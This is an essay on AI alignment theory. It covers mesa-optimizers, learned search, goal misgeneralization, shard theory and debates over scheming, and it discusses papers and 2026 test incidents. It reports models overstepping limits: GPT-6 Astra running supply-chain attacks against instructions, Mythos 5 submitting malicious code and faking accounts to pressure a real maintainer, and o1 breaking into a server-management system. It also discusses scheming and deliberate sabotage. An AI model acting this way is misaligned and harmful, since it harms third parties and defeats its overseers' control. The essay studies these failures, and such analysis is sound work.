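Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead, also in 2024, in a different network, which suggests moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without its usual search and gave it puzzles that require seeing a few moves ahead. Patching the activations on the square of the player's second move made the network much less likely to find the right first move, while patching most other squares had little effect. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The study shows that a chess network may still do some search after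 the search program is removed. It doesn't show that the DeepMind network looks ahead, and Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate a wider ability to plan.

### Several methods in one network

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They found that the model reached this answer both in two steps, by first identifying Texas, and through a learned association between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route influenced the answer despite the direct association.

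Another probable case comes from the grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues, where GPT-OSS-20B represented roughly where the goal was but still made needless moves towards a useless key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training was competing with the goal in its instructions.

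A network may also build a map out of simple heuristics. Beckmann and colleagues tracked one taxi network through training and found that it could identify legal turns and the rough direction of the destination before it could reliably distinguish one corner from another. It seems to have first grouped corners by their legal turns and later separated the corners within each group, and much of that grouping remained at the end of training.

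A single network can contain a partial world model, a plan and a collection of heuristics, in a balance that depends on the task and the training. The Sokoban network needs plans because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, while shortcuts work well for arithmetic with small numbers. Generalizing from these experiments to the most capable systems is therefore risky. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. We should expect models that complete such long tasks to have some knowledge of what actions lead to, but studying how a model writes a couplet or adds two numbers reveals little about how it organizes a day's work. On long tasks, models also commonly write plans and notes and reread them later. These plans are explicit even if the network itself has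 no lasting record of what it is trying to do.

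## Why was the mesa-optimizer defined by an explicit objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues called their Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, taking "mesa" as the Greek for "below". Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a second optimizer one level down, inside the trained network, with an objective that nobody had chosen.

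### Search, candidates and a stored score

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for whatever scores high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The system must therefore search among candidates, such as possible outputs, plans or policies, and contain the objective that scores them. A car's navigation unit does this, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer, because its search came from programmers, not from training.

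A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by considering different ways to close a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a system can be *optimized* for a result without optimizing for anything itself, and that only its internal structure shows whether it is an optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two reasons for not defining mesa-optimizers by their behaviour. The first is the old objection that any behaviour, even a bottle cap's, fits some objective. The second is that a system that works out its actions from a stored objective should keep pursuing that objective competently in situations its designers never considered, whereas a bottle cap leaks if it is put on a bottle of the wrong size. The paper draws an analogy with evolution, which selected both plants and people for leaving descendants. Plants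 follow heuristics that evolution tuned in advance, but people also plan, so they can build computers or decide not to have children.

The second reason is that Hubinger and colleagues assumed search was enough to make a system's aims coherent. They explained in a footnote that they were ultimately worried about a system pushing the world in some coherent but unsafe direction, and admitted that it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient for coherence. They therefore included the explicit objective in the definition as a plausible mechanism for the danger, without claiming to have shown that it was the only one.

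### Three objectives in a maze

The *base objective* is the criterion training uses to select among networks. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the resulting network uses to select among its own candidates, if that network is an optimizer. The *behavioural objective* is the objective an observer would infer from a complete record of the system's behaviour.

Suppose we train an agent to find its way through mazes, rewarding it when it reaches a door, and every door in training happens to be red. Training might produce an agent that searches for routes to doors, or one that searches for routes to red things. Now we put the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red chair:

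| Objective | Red door, in training | Blue door | Red chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door (base objective) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach something red (possible mesa-objective) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both agents earn full marks in training. In the new maze, the second one plans an efficient route to the chair. Its skill at mazes has carried over, but it is using that skill for something else. Hubinger and colleagues express the difficulty in two lines:

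$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

Training selects the weights $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective. The agent selects that policy using its own mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training does not score $O_{\text{mesa}}$ directly, so it can change $O_{\text{mesa}}$ only through the behaviour that $O_{\text{mesa}}$ leads to. In the red-door mazes, the two objectives lead to the same behaviour.

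In the maze, an observer who had seen enough would infer the mesa-objective correctly. An observer can get it wrong when the agent has false beliefs. A cleaning robot might have the mesa-objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believe that vacuuming destroys dirt. The base objective is a clean room, and anyone who had only watched the robot clean would say that it wanted one. If the robot learned that the dirt was still in the bag, it would stop cleaning.

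Training may even favour the wrong objective, because a proxy often takes less computation to use. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can learn to avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

### Why training might produce search

Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training does not favor a model that searches for moves. Chess has too many positions to have a rule for each. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search generalizes better on varied tasks, because it only has to find a good action for the situation at hand, while heuristics have to cover every situation in advance.

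They illustrate this with a toy model. Training has a fixed budget $P$ of "optimization power", measured by how many times it can halve the set of remaining options. Spending $f(x)$ of the budget gives the network a search of power $x$, which it can use in full in every situation. The rest of the budget goes on tuning heuristics, and has to be divided among $N$ situations that have nothing in common. The best amount of search is then

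$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose the budget is 10,000 and a search of power $x$ uses $x^2$ of it. With 2 situations, the best $x$ is 1, and nearly all of the budget goes to heuristics. With 100 situations, the best $x$ is 50, which uses a quarter of the budget. With 200 situations, the best $x$ is 100, which uses the whole budget.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that the situations have nothing in common, since a heuristic that helps in one chess position usually helps in thousands of others. They also predicted that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela's network fits this prediction, though it is evidence about only one network.

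Their other argument is about compression. A general method for finding routes is shorter than a list of every turn through a long maze. If training favors simple solutions, it might produce the general method even when it only uses one maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a later forum post, disputes this step. The arithmetic networks that Nikankin and colleagues examined also fit it poorly, since subtraction has a short general method and those networks used many small rules instead.

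Several conditions should make search more likely, according to Hubinger and colleagues:

- The tasks are varied, or involve predicting people, who plan and so are easier to predict for a system that can represent planning.
- The network is large and can carry out many kinds of computation.
- It has a memory in which to keep intermediate results.
- Training favours short descriptions and doesn't penalize long computations.
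- Training can reach the search through small changes that each improve performance, since a half-built search may be useless.

A system should be less likely to learn to search if it is kept to a narrow task or given a search algorithm written by programmers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" treated dangerous mesa-optimizers as a matter for future systems. Today's language models meet most of the conditions that favour learned search, because they learn from human writing, work on very varied tasks and can write out intermediate steps. The argument is therefore more relevant than it was in 2019, but it is still about what training favours, and only looking inside the networks can show what training has produced.

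### Do people qualify?

Humans were the paper's main example of mesa-optimizers, but Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that they don't meet its definition. People usually consider three or four options at most when making a decision, so heuristics have already ruled out most possibilities before any comparison starts. Barnett also saw little reason to think that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective function. If people are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, then a machine could be too. Barnett preferred to describe the problem by its outcome, as a system that, once deployed, does something so bad that we would rather it had failed completely.

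Wei Dai replied in the comments that the September 11 attackers must have searched for plans that served an objective. Barnett accepted that a person who listed possible actions, rated the downsides of each, and picked the one with the smallest downsides would count, and that terrorist organizations perhaps deliberate this way. But he said that most human action is more like walking around or looking for food. Dai then asked why an objective stored in a neural network's connections shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that something is explicit only if one can easily extract it, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

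Dai and Barnett were partly talking about different requirements. Dai is clearly right that people sometimes search for plans, and Barnett is probably right that no single function in the brain scores everything a person does. Someone trying to get out of debt can keep that aim in mind while comparing ways to save money. The aim is then a represented goal, though it may play no part in choosing lunch. So people seem to satisfy the definition for some goals, some of the time.

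Some of the time may be enough, as another commenter showed with an example about a prison. One prisoner would walk out if she found a door open, but never plans an escape. If the prison has five layers of security and each fails independently one time in ten, she gets out with a probability of

$$0.1^5=0.00001.$$

A second prisoner lives much the same way but spends an hour a day planning to break out. The calculation is worthless for him, because he will look for a moment when all five layers fail together. The warden should worry about him almost as much as about someone who plans all day.

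### Defining the problem without search

Barnett suggested keeping the term "mesa-optimizer" but basing it on Dennett's intentional stance. A network could then have a goal that differs from the base objective without doing any internal search. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, distinguished three worries. The broadest is that a system generalizes badly in any way, and the narrowest is that it contains an explicit search, world model and utility function. Shah wanted people to concentrate on the case in between, in which the system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal that differs from the base objective.

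One of Hubinger's co-authors largely agreed. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are optimizers, and cared more about the claim that a system's goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it. But he thought a solution would need some theory of how agents work inside. The behavioural definition covers more of the dangerous cases, but it gives engineers nothing specific to look for in a network, and the formal tests for goals often disagree about the same behaviour.

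Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, criticized the definition on different grounds. *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two things that people call optimization. In *selection*, a process can try many options, score each one and output the best. In *control*, a system acts in the world and gets only one attempt, as a heat-seeking missile does. The missile may track its target with a simple world model and calculate its course from a formula. Without a search, it has no goal under the mesa-optimizer definition, which covers only selection. A chess program does both, since it searches through possible moves to control a real game.

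In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski applied this to trained networks. A *mesa-searcher* runs an internal search for ways to reach an objective. A *mesa-controller* is any learned system that steers effectively towards an objective, including mesa-searchers and systems that work like thermostats or have memorized what to do.

Demski doubts that anyone can say exactly where search stops. Suppose we have 100 metres of fence and want the largest rectangular pen. If one side is $w$ metres long, the area is $w(50-w)$. We could try every width, improve an initial guess, use calculus to get 25 metres directly, or look up the answer in a table. All four methods produce the same pen, although the first is plainly a search and the last plainly isn't. Calculus also uses an explicit objective, the formula for the area, without comparing any candidates, so a system can meet one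 half of the 2019 definition without meeting the other.

Demski considered a mesa-controller as concerning as an equally effective mesa-searcher, because the consequences are the same. Richard Ngo objected that the term then covers every highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that have no goals beyond their current output, such as a program that aims only to answer the current question, but was unsure how to define this exclusion exactly.

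Demski also gives what is probably the best argument for keeping the explicit objective. If a network learns one harmful habit by accident, we have little reason to expect its other habits to do harm in the same direction. Those habits would do so if the network had compressed its strategies into a single stored objective. Demski doesn't think this justifies leaving mesa-controllers out of the problem, but accepts that a successful theory might have to start from stored objectives.

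### A weaker condition

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) set a weaker requirement than the 2019 definition. They say a policy plans towards *internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes.

Ngo and colleagues' clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned model of how its actions change the world and another of how much reward each state brings. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and refines the better ones. Its goal is easy to locate because it is in the reward model. But they also count a single network that has learned to do something equivalent without separate parts, with its predictions and favoured outcomes implicit in its weights and activations. They therefore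 use "represented" more loosely than it is used in the phrase "represented goal".

They don't require one objective function that scores everything. A policy may have several goals, some that its developers wanted and some that they didn't, and these may conflict in a new situation, much as a person's motives do. In an endnote, they say that requiring an internal value, reward or utility function would bring their definition closer to that of a mesa-optimizer, but that it is hard to specify what would count as such a function. A later forum post, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, similarly describes mesa-optimization more loosely, as a messy mixture of heuristics and search spread through a network, and argues that current models probably do it already.

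People meet the weaker condition whenever they act on a plan, so Barnett's first objection no longer applies. The Sokoban network seems to meet it too, since it drops a path that runs into a wall and its plans determine its moves. The condition still excludes a network that only follows heuristics. Barnett described one that moves towards any key in sight because keys led to reward in training. That network makes no predictions, so by this account it has no internally-represented goal, even if it keeps collecting useless keys.

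## Can learned heuristics be dangerous without an explicit objective?

A network that heads for every key in sight can do little harm. In a follow-up post, Barnett tried to show that an agent built from such rules could be far more capable and still go badly wrong, even if it never searches for whatever scores highest on a stored objective.

### The switch-case agent

Barnett's agent repeatedly works out which of several situations it is in and carries out the actions listed for that situation. He called it a *switch-case agent*, after the switch statement, a programming instruction that picks which of several pieces of code to run.

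Barnett imagined training a network to land a spacecraft in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. A real landing pad is marked by a flag on either side, but the network might learn three rules about colour instead. If the red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps the two figures, and if it is directly below, it runs both at 35%. If the real pad is blue and somebody has painted a crater red, the craft flies competently to the crater. We could say that it is mistaken about where the pad is, or that it wants red ground, but Barnett thought both descriptions were only our ways of making sense of the rules. The craft has located the red ground correctly, so we can't count on more knowledge to send it to the pad.

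An agent that follows only three thruster rules can't threaten anyone, so Barnett let the agent's actions include subroutines of any complexity, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental limit on how competent such an agent could become.

Hubinger replied that this was still optimization, with an objective made up of separate pieces for each situation. He expected researchers to be able to read such an objective fairly easily, and worried more about agents whose objective changes as a result of their own optimizing, as people's seem to. He also thought that an agent needs optimization to become robustly capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about that. In response, Barnett gave the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent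 an objective that this person maximizes, but it would only repeat the instructions. He thought the distinction mattered in practice because a tool that searches networks for one well-defined objective would probably fail on an agent like his.

Another commenter objected that computing the fastest route to Paris is itself a search. The commenter added that evolution could have built people entirely out of heuristics, so the fact that people search suggests that heuristics alone can't compete. Barnett agreed that the subroutine searches, but argued that the fault lies in the outer loop that decides when to run it.

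Suppose a delivery robot has learned to plan a route to the address on any label it sees. Its planner compares routes by travel time, as its makers want. At a railway station, the robot starts taking people's suitcases to the addresses on their labels. Barnett is right that examining the planner's objective wouldn't reveal the fault. But Hubinger has a point about competence, since the robot couldn't take the suitcases far without the planner.

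### Coins and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system keeps its skill in new situations but uses it for an end nobody intended. Its best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

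The agent did sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment on the same game, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, hardly better than a baseline agent's 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

A little variety in training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

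Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a misdirected agent from one that has stopped working. Using the "agent or device" test of Orseau and colleagues, they count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns little reward and its paths, on average, look more like an agent's than a device's. In a small grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent's to a path that led to the goal's former location. It assigned 7% to a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly when it started somewhere else.

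The CoinRun agent has one part that resembles a stored objective. Its training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the actor was aiming for the place with the highest estimates, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If it had been, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept going right all 114 times, so predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer.

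Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to make a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes, apparently because that state doesn't represent the coin. A heuristic such as "go right and avoid obstacles" would explain all of this. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments don't address whether the agent searches internally.

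They also built a game that Barnett had proposed, in which an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

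Goal misgeneralization is harder to establish in language models, because outsiders rarely know what their training rewarded. Without knowing the reward, they can't check whether a model's bad behavior would score poorly by it, which suggests misgeneralization, or score well, which suggests that the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues cite a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, misgeneralized when it competently answered questions about how to commit crimes, but they call the example speculative.

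A more recent case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran it through simulated hacking exercises with its cyber safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, tampering with software outside the exercise that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra occasionally did this even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

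The model kept its skill and used it in ways nobody had sanctioned, so this looks like goal misgeneralization. But if training had rewarded solving such exercises by any route, the reward would be at fault. In a separate study of cheating in its tests, AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability across developers, and concluded that the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

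### Does serious harm need a stored objective?

A missed coin is a long way from a catastrophe. Hubinger's reply to Barnett suggests an argument that serious danger does require an explicit objective:

1. A system can do very great harm only if it keeps going when it meets new obstacles.
2. To get past new obstacles, it has to search for ways around them.
3. A search has to score its candidates by some criterion.
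4. That criterion is a represented objective.

A system can cause great harm without persistence. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital put faulty software into use and lost about 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. The program didn't resist anyone, and the losses ended when staff stopped it. Persistence matters more when people have time to notice the harm and respond. They would probably have time in most cases where an AI system could take control from them, but they would have less if thousands of copies of a model made the same mistake within an hour.

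Persistence doesn't always require search inside the system. A bacterium that swims into a dead end tumbles and tries another direction without comparing routes. Influenza viruses get around people's immunity every few years because mutations that help them escape it spread, although no virus compares options or stores an aim. Training may also have exposed a language model to so many blocked paths that it has a ready response to most new ones, such as trying another account when the first lacks permission. The claim that persistence requires internal search is much stronger when a system has to overcome several obstacles together. A prisoner who only walks through open doors will hardly ever get past five layers of security, and a system with neither luck nor a plan would do no better.

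Demski doubts that heuristics are harmless just because they don't involve planning. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that a trained network compresses its strategies heavily, so it will pick up themes that many effective strategies share, such as gaining resources. A network could therefore acquire a general habit of gathering money or access without working out what they are for, much as the agent in the chest game gathers keys. Demski's counterargument was that separate bad habits have no reason to work toward the same outcome. That is less reassuring for a habit of gaining power, which can do harm on its own, though such a habit might still fail against an obstacle unlike anything in training.

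Search needs a criterion almost by definition, but the criterion may have little to do with the harm. The delivery robot that steals suitcases, for example, scores its routes by travel time. The Sokoban network chooses among paths by the strength of its activations, not by the reward it was supposed to earn.

Even a criterion that does specify the system's goal may last for only one task. A *reasoning model*, a language model that writes out its thinking before it acts, can write down what it has to achieve, list several plans and pick the most promising. This text is an explicit goal, since the model reads it back and acts on it. Given a different request, the same weights will produce an equally hard search for something else. So even if every step of the argument holds, it doesn't show that the weights contain a fixed objective, which is what people feared from a mesa-optimizer. The weights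 may instead carry over habits about how to pursue any goal, including how long to persist and which means to rule out. Bad habits of this kind could make an innocent request dangerous.

### Shards and goal slots

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two alignment researchers, set out *shard theory* in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) as an attempt to describe such habits and explain how they form. When a baby gets some juice, its brain's reward system strengthens whatever activity led to the juice, such as reaching for a pouch. Many similar events build up a *shard*, a bundle of influences on behaviour that becomes active in situations like those that formed it. Later the shard can draw on the child's knowledge of the house and contribute to a plan for getting to the fridge, while shards for company or approval contribute to other plans. A system of this kind may search, but it doesn't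 score everything it does against a single objective. In a separate essay, Turner argued that reward shapes a trained system's drives without necessarily becoming its goal.

In 2023, Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues found some support for this in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on factors such as how close the cheese was. Eleven of the network's channels tracked the cheese's position, and the researchers could partly redirect the network by editing them. So this network had more than one goal, and it represented at least one of them.

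Turner suggested that developers might not need to give a system a perfect objective if they could instil one strong, lasting drive. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the balance between the system's drives might change once it was capable enough to reflect on them. We don't have much evidence about whether this would happen, because small maze networks don't reflect on their drives.

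The disagreement over what goals are matters most for *scheming*, in which a system behaves well during training because it has worked out that this will help it pursue other aims later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained by ordinary methods. One of his reasons was the counting argument that almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to behave well in training, while few goals match what its developers want, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

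Nora Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has trained on photographs with ten possible labels, and we show it 1,000 new ones. There are

$$10^{1000}$$

ways to label them and only one is entirely correct, yet trained networks label most new photographs correctly. Belrose and Pope also rejected the assumption that a network has a slot for a goal, which training fills with one of many possible contents. They called this assumption *goal realism*. On their own view, a goal is a summary of many patterns in a system's behaviour, so there is no slot and nothing to count.

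Hubinger answered that the photograph example relies on counting the wrong things. Training favours simple solutions, and labelling photographs at random is extremely complicated, but a schemer with a simple goal might not be. Carlsmith had put little weight on exact counting. He argued more loosely that scheming can arise in many ways and so deserves to be taken seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it. The photograph example defeats a strict counting argument, but it doesn't explain why training would avoid scheming.

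Some networks do have something like a goal slot. The taxi network keeps the direction of its destination in a goal compass, and researchers can turn the taxi by changing it. But the network's input sets a new direction for each ride, as one would expect in a system that serves many destinations, whereas the counting argument depends on a slot that training fills once with a lasting aim. A network without a goal slot could still behave well only when people are watching, if it had separate habits for tests and real work. It wouldn't be scheming in Carlsmith's sense, though, unless it had worked out why this helped.

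In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that an AI wants something if it steers towards it, whatever the mechanism. One of their examples is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its model o1 in 2024. A fault had kept the target server from starting, so the exercise was impossible as set. The model found a way into the system that managed the servers and started the target with a command that printed the secret it was looking for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on hard tasks to reward this sort of tenacity.

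They agree with shard theorists that a trained system won't simply want its reward, but they conclude, much more bleakly, that it will end up with strange wants that leave no room for people. Their definition is sensible for deciding whether a system is dangerous now, but less useful for predicting what the system will steer towards next. The o1 model went after the secret because that was its task in the exercise, and we can't infer from its persistence there what it would pursue without instructions.

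### Errors that point in no direction

If a model has a lasting unwanted aim, we might expect its failures to resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has a large bias, and one whose wrong answers vary between attempts has a large variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

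The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now far behind the best. The longer these models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions and more incoherent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence, but this is seldom possible outside an exam because actions in the world are hard to undo.

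Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, an optimizer moving towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there steadily. Based on all their results, the researchers predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

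The measurements are useful, but they don't support the prediction as well as they seem to. Consider a single programming test that a model passes with probability $p$. The split becomes

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}},$$

so the error-incoherence is simply $p$. A model that deliberately sabotages its work one time in ten, with a careful plan each time, would score 0.9 and look like a source of random accidents. The measure compares the outcomes of different attempts and doesn't show whether the model pursued an end within any one of them.

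It also requires a correct answer to compare with, so it can't cover most open-ended work. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, makes this objection and concludes that the study is a poor basis for policy. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, and worry that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

They also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds, because optimizers of a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. This is another counting argument. Networks that label photographs correctly are just as rare among all possible networks, but training still produces them.

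### An agent that called its own attack harmful

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed and caused no real-world harm.

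According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model ruled out one method early on because, it wrote, causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and continued the attack.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI then tried to find out why. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or asked it whether going on with the attack would be harmful. The model agreed that it would be when asked, but attacked anyway when allowed to continue. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The model often justified itself by wrongly concluding that the target was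 simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found similar inconsistencies in other models, including GPT-6 Astra.

When Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). If we count every run without an unsanctioned action as a pass, the error-incoherence of the original 43 runs is 34/43, or about 0.79, which suggests a series of accidents. In the replays, where a pass means not starting the attack, it is only 0.17, which suggests a systematic failure. The same model produced both results, so a high score over many fresh attempts doesn't rule out very consistent behaviour once the model has started down a certain path.

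The incident is strong evidence that a model can keep pursuing a goal through new obstacles. The testers set that goal explicitly by specifying the flag in the instructions, so the failure doesn't require a hidden objective that differs from the task. Anthropic's review of other incidents supports this. Anthropic found two recurring problems: the model tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

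The gap between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did is harder to interpret. A smoker who calls smoking harmful and then lights a cigarette isn't hiding an aim, and the model may likewise have one set of habits for answering questions about harm and another for finishing tasks. Shard theory would predict something like this. But a system with a single objective could behave the same way if it had learned that people like to hear that attacks are harmful. The model's one-sided mistakes are evidence against carelessness alone, which would sometimes have made it too cautious. They suggest that something in the model favours conclusions that let it continue, though this could be a stored objective or a habit that training happened to reward. AISI says the model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what drove its actions, and that finding out would take further experiments and more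 information about how Anthropic trained it.

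## Could inspection find a goal that is written down nowhere?

If engineers could read the goal inside a model such as Mythos 5, they would not have to infer it from what the model does or writes, and they might even be able to replace it. But if the model's behaviour comes from many separate habits, there may be no single goal to read, and finding one bad habit would reveal little about the others.

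### Replacing a stored goal

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, proposed replacing a network's goals directly. His post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* sums up the proposal as "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would find the network's search process and its concept of the target they want, such as what its user intends. They would then set the search to look for plans that achieve that target. Wentworth assumes that the network has concepts people can recognize, and that its search can serve many different goals, as a car's navigation unit accepts any address.

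If both assumptions hold, engineers could write the mesa-objective themselves instead of relying on training to produce the right one. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also expected that they would have to replace the objective repeatedly during training, starting while the search was only partly formed.

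Rohin Shah replied that the systems we care about probably won't contain such a search. No network has the computing power to compare $10^{100}$ plans. A network might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans, and a new goal doesn't change how the network does that. Suppose a travel assistant has learned to think only of flights. If engineers retarget it to minimize pollution, it will pick the cleanest flight and never consider the train. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program's shortcuts for judging who is winning would be useless if someone retargeted it to collect pawns.

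Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful estimate whichever square is the destination. He also thought people have a retargetable search, citing a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he admitted that most people act from habit most of the time. Shah came to accept that retargeting might work if a system repeatedly calls a general search to solve smaller problems and engineers change only the outermost call. He still expected real systems to be more specialized.

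### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried something like retargeting on the network that sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the top right-hand corner. They picked out the 11 cheese-tracking channels by eye from 128 about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze, and these 11 have high values where the cheese is.

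To check that the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the activations in them with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

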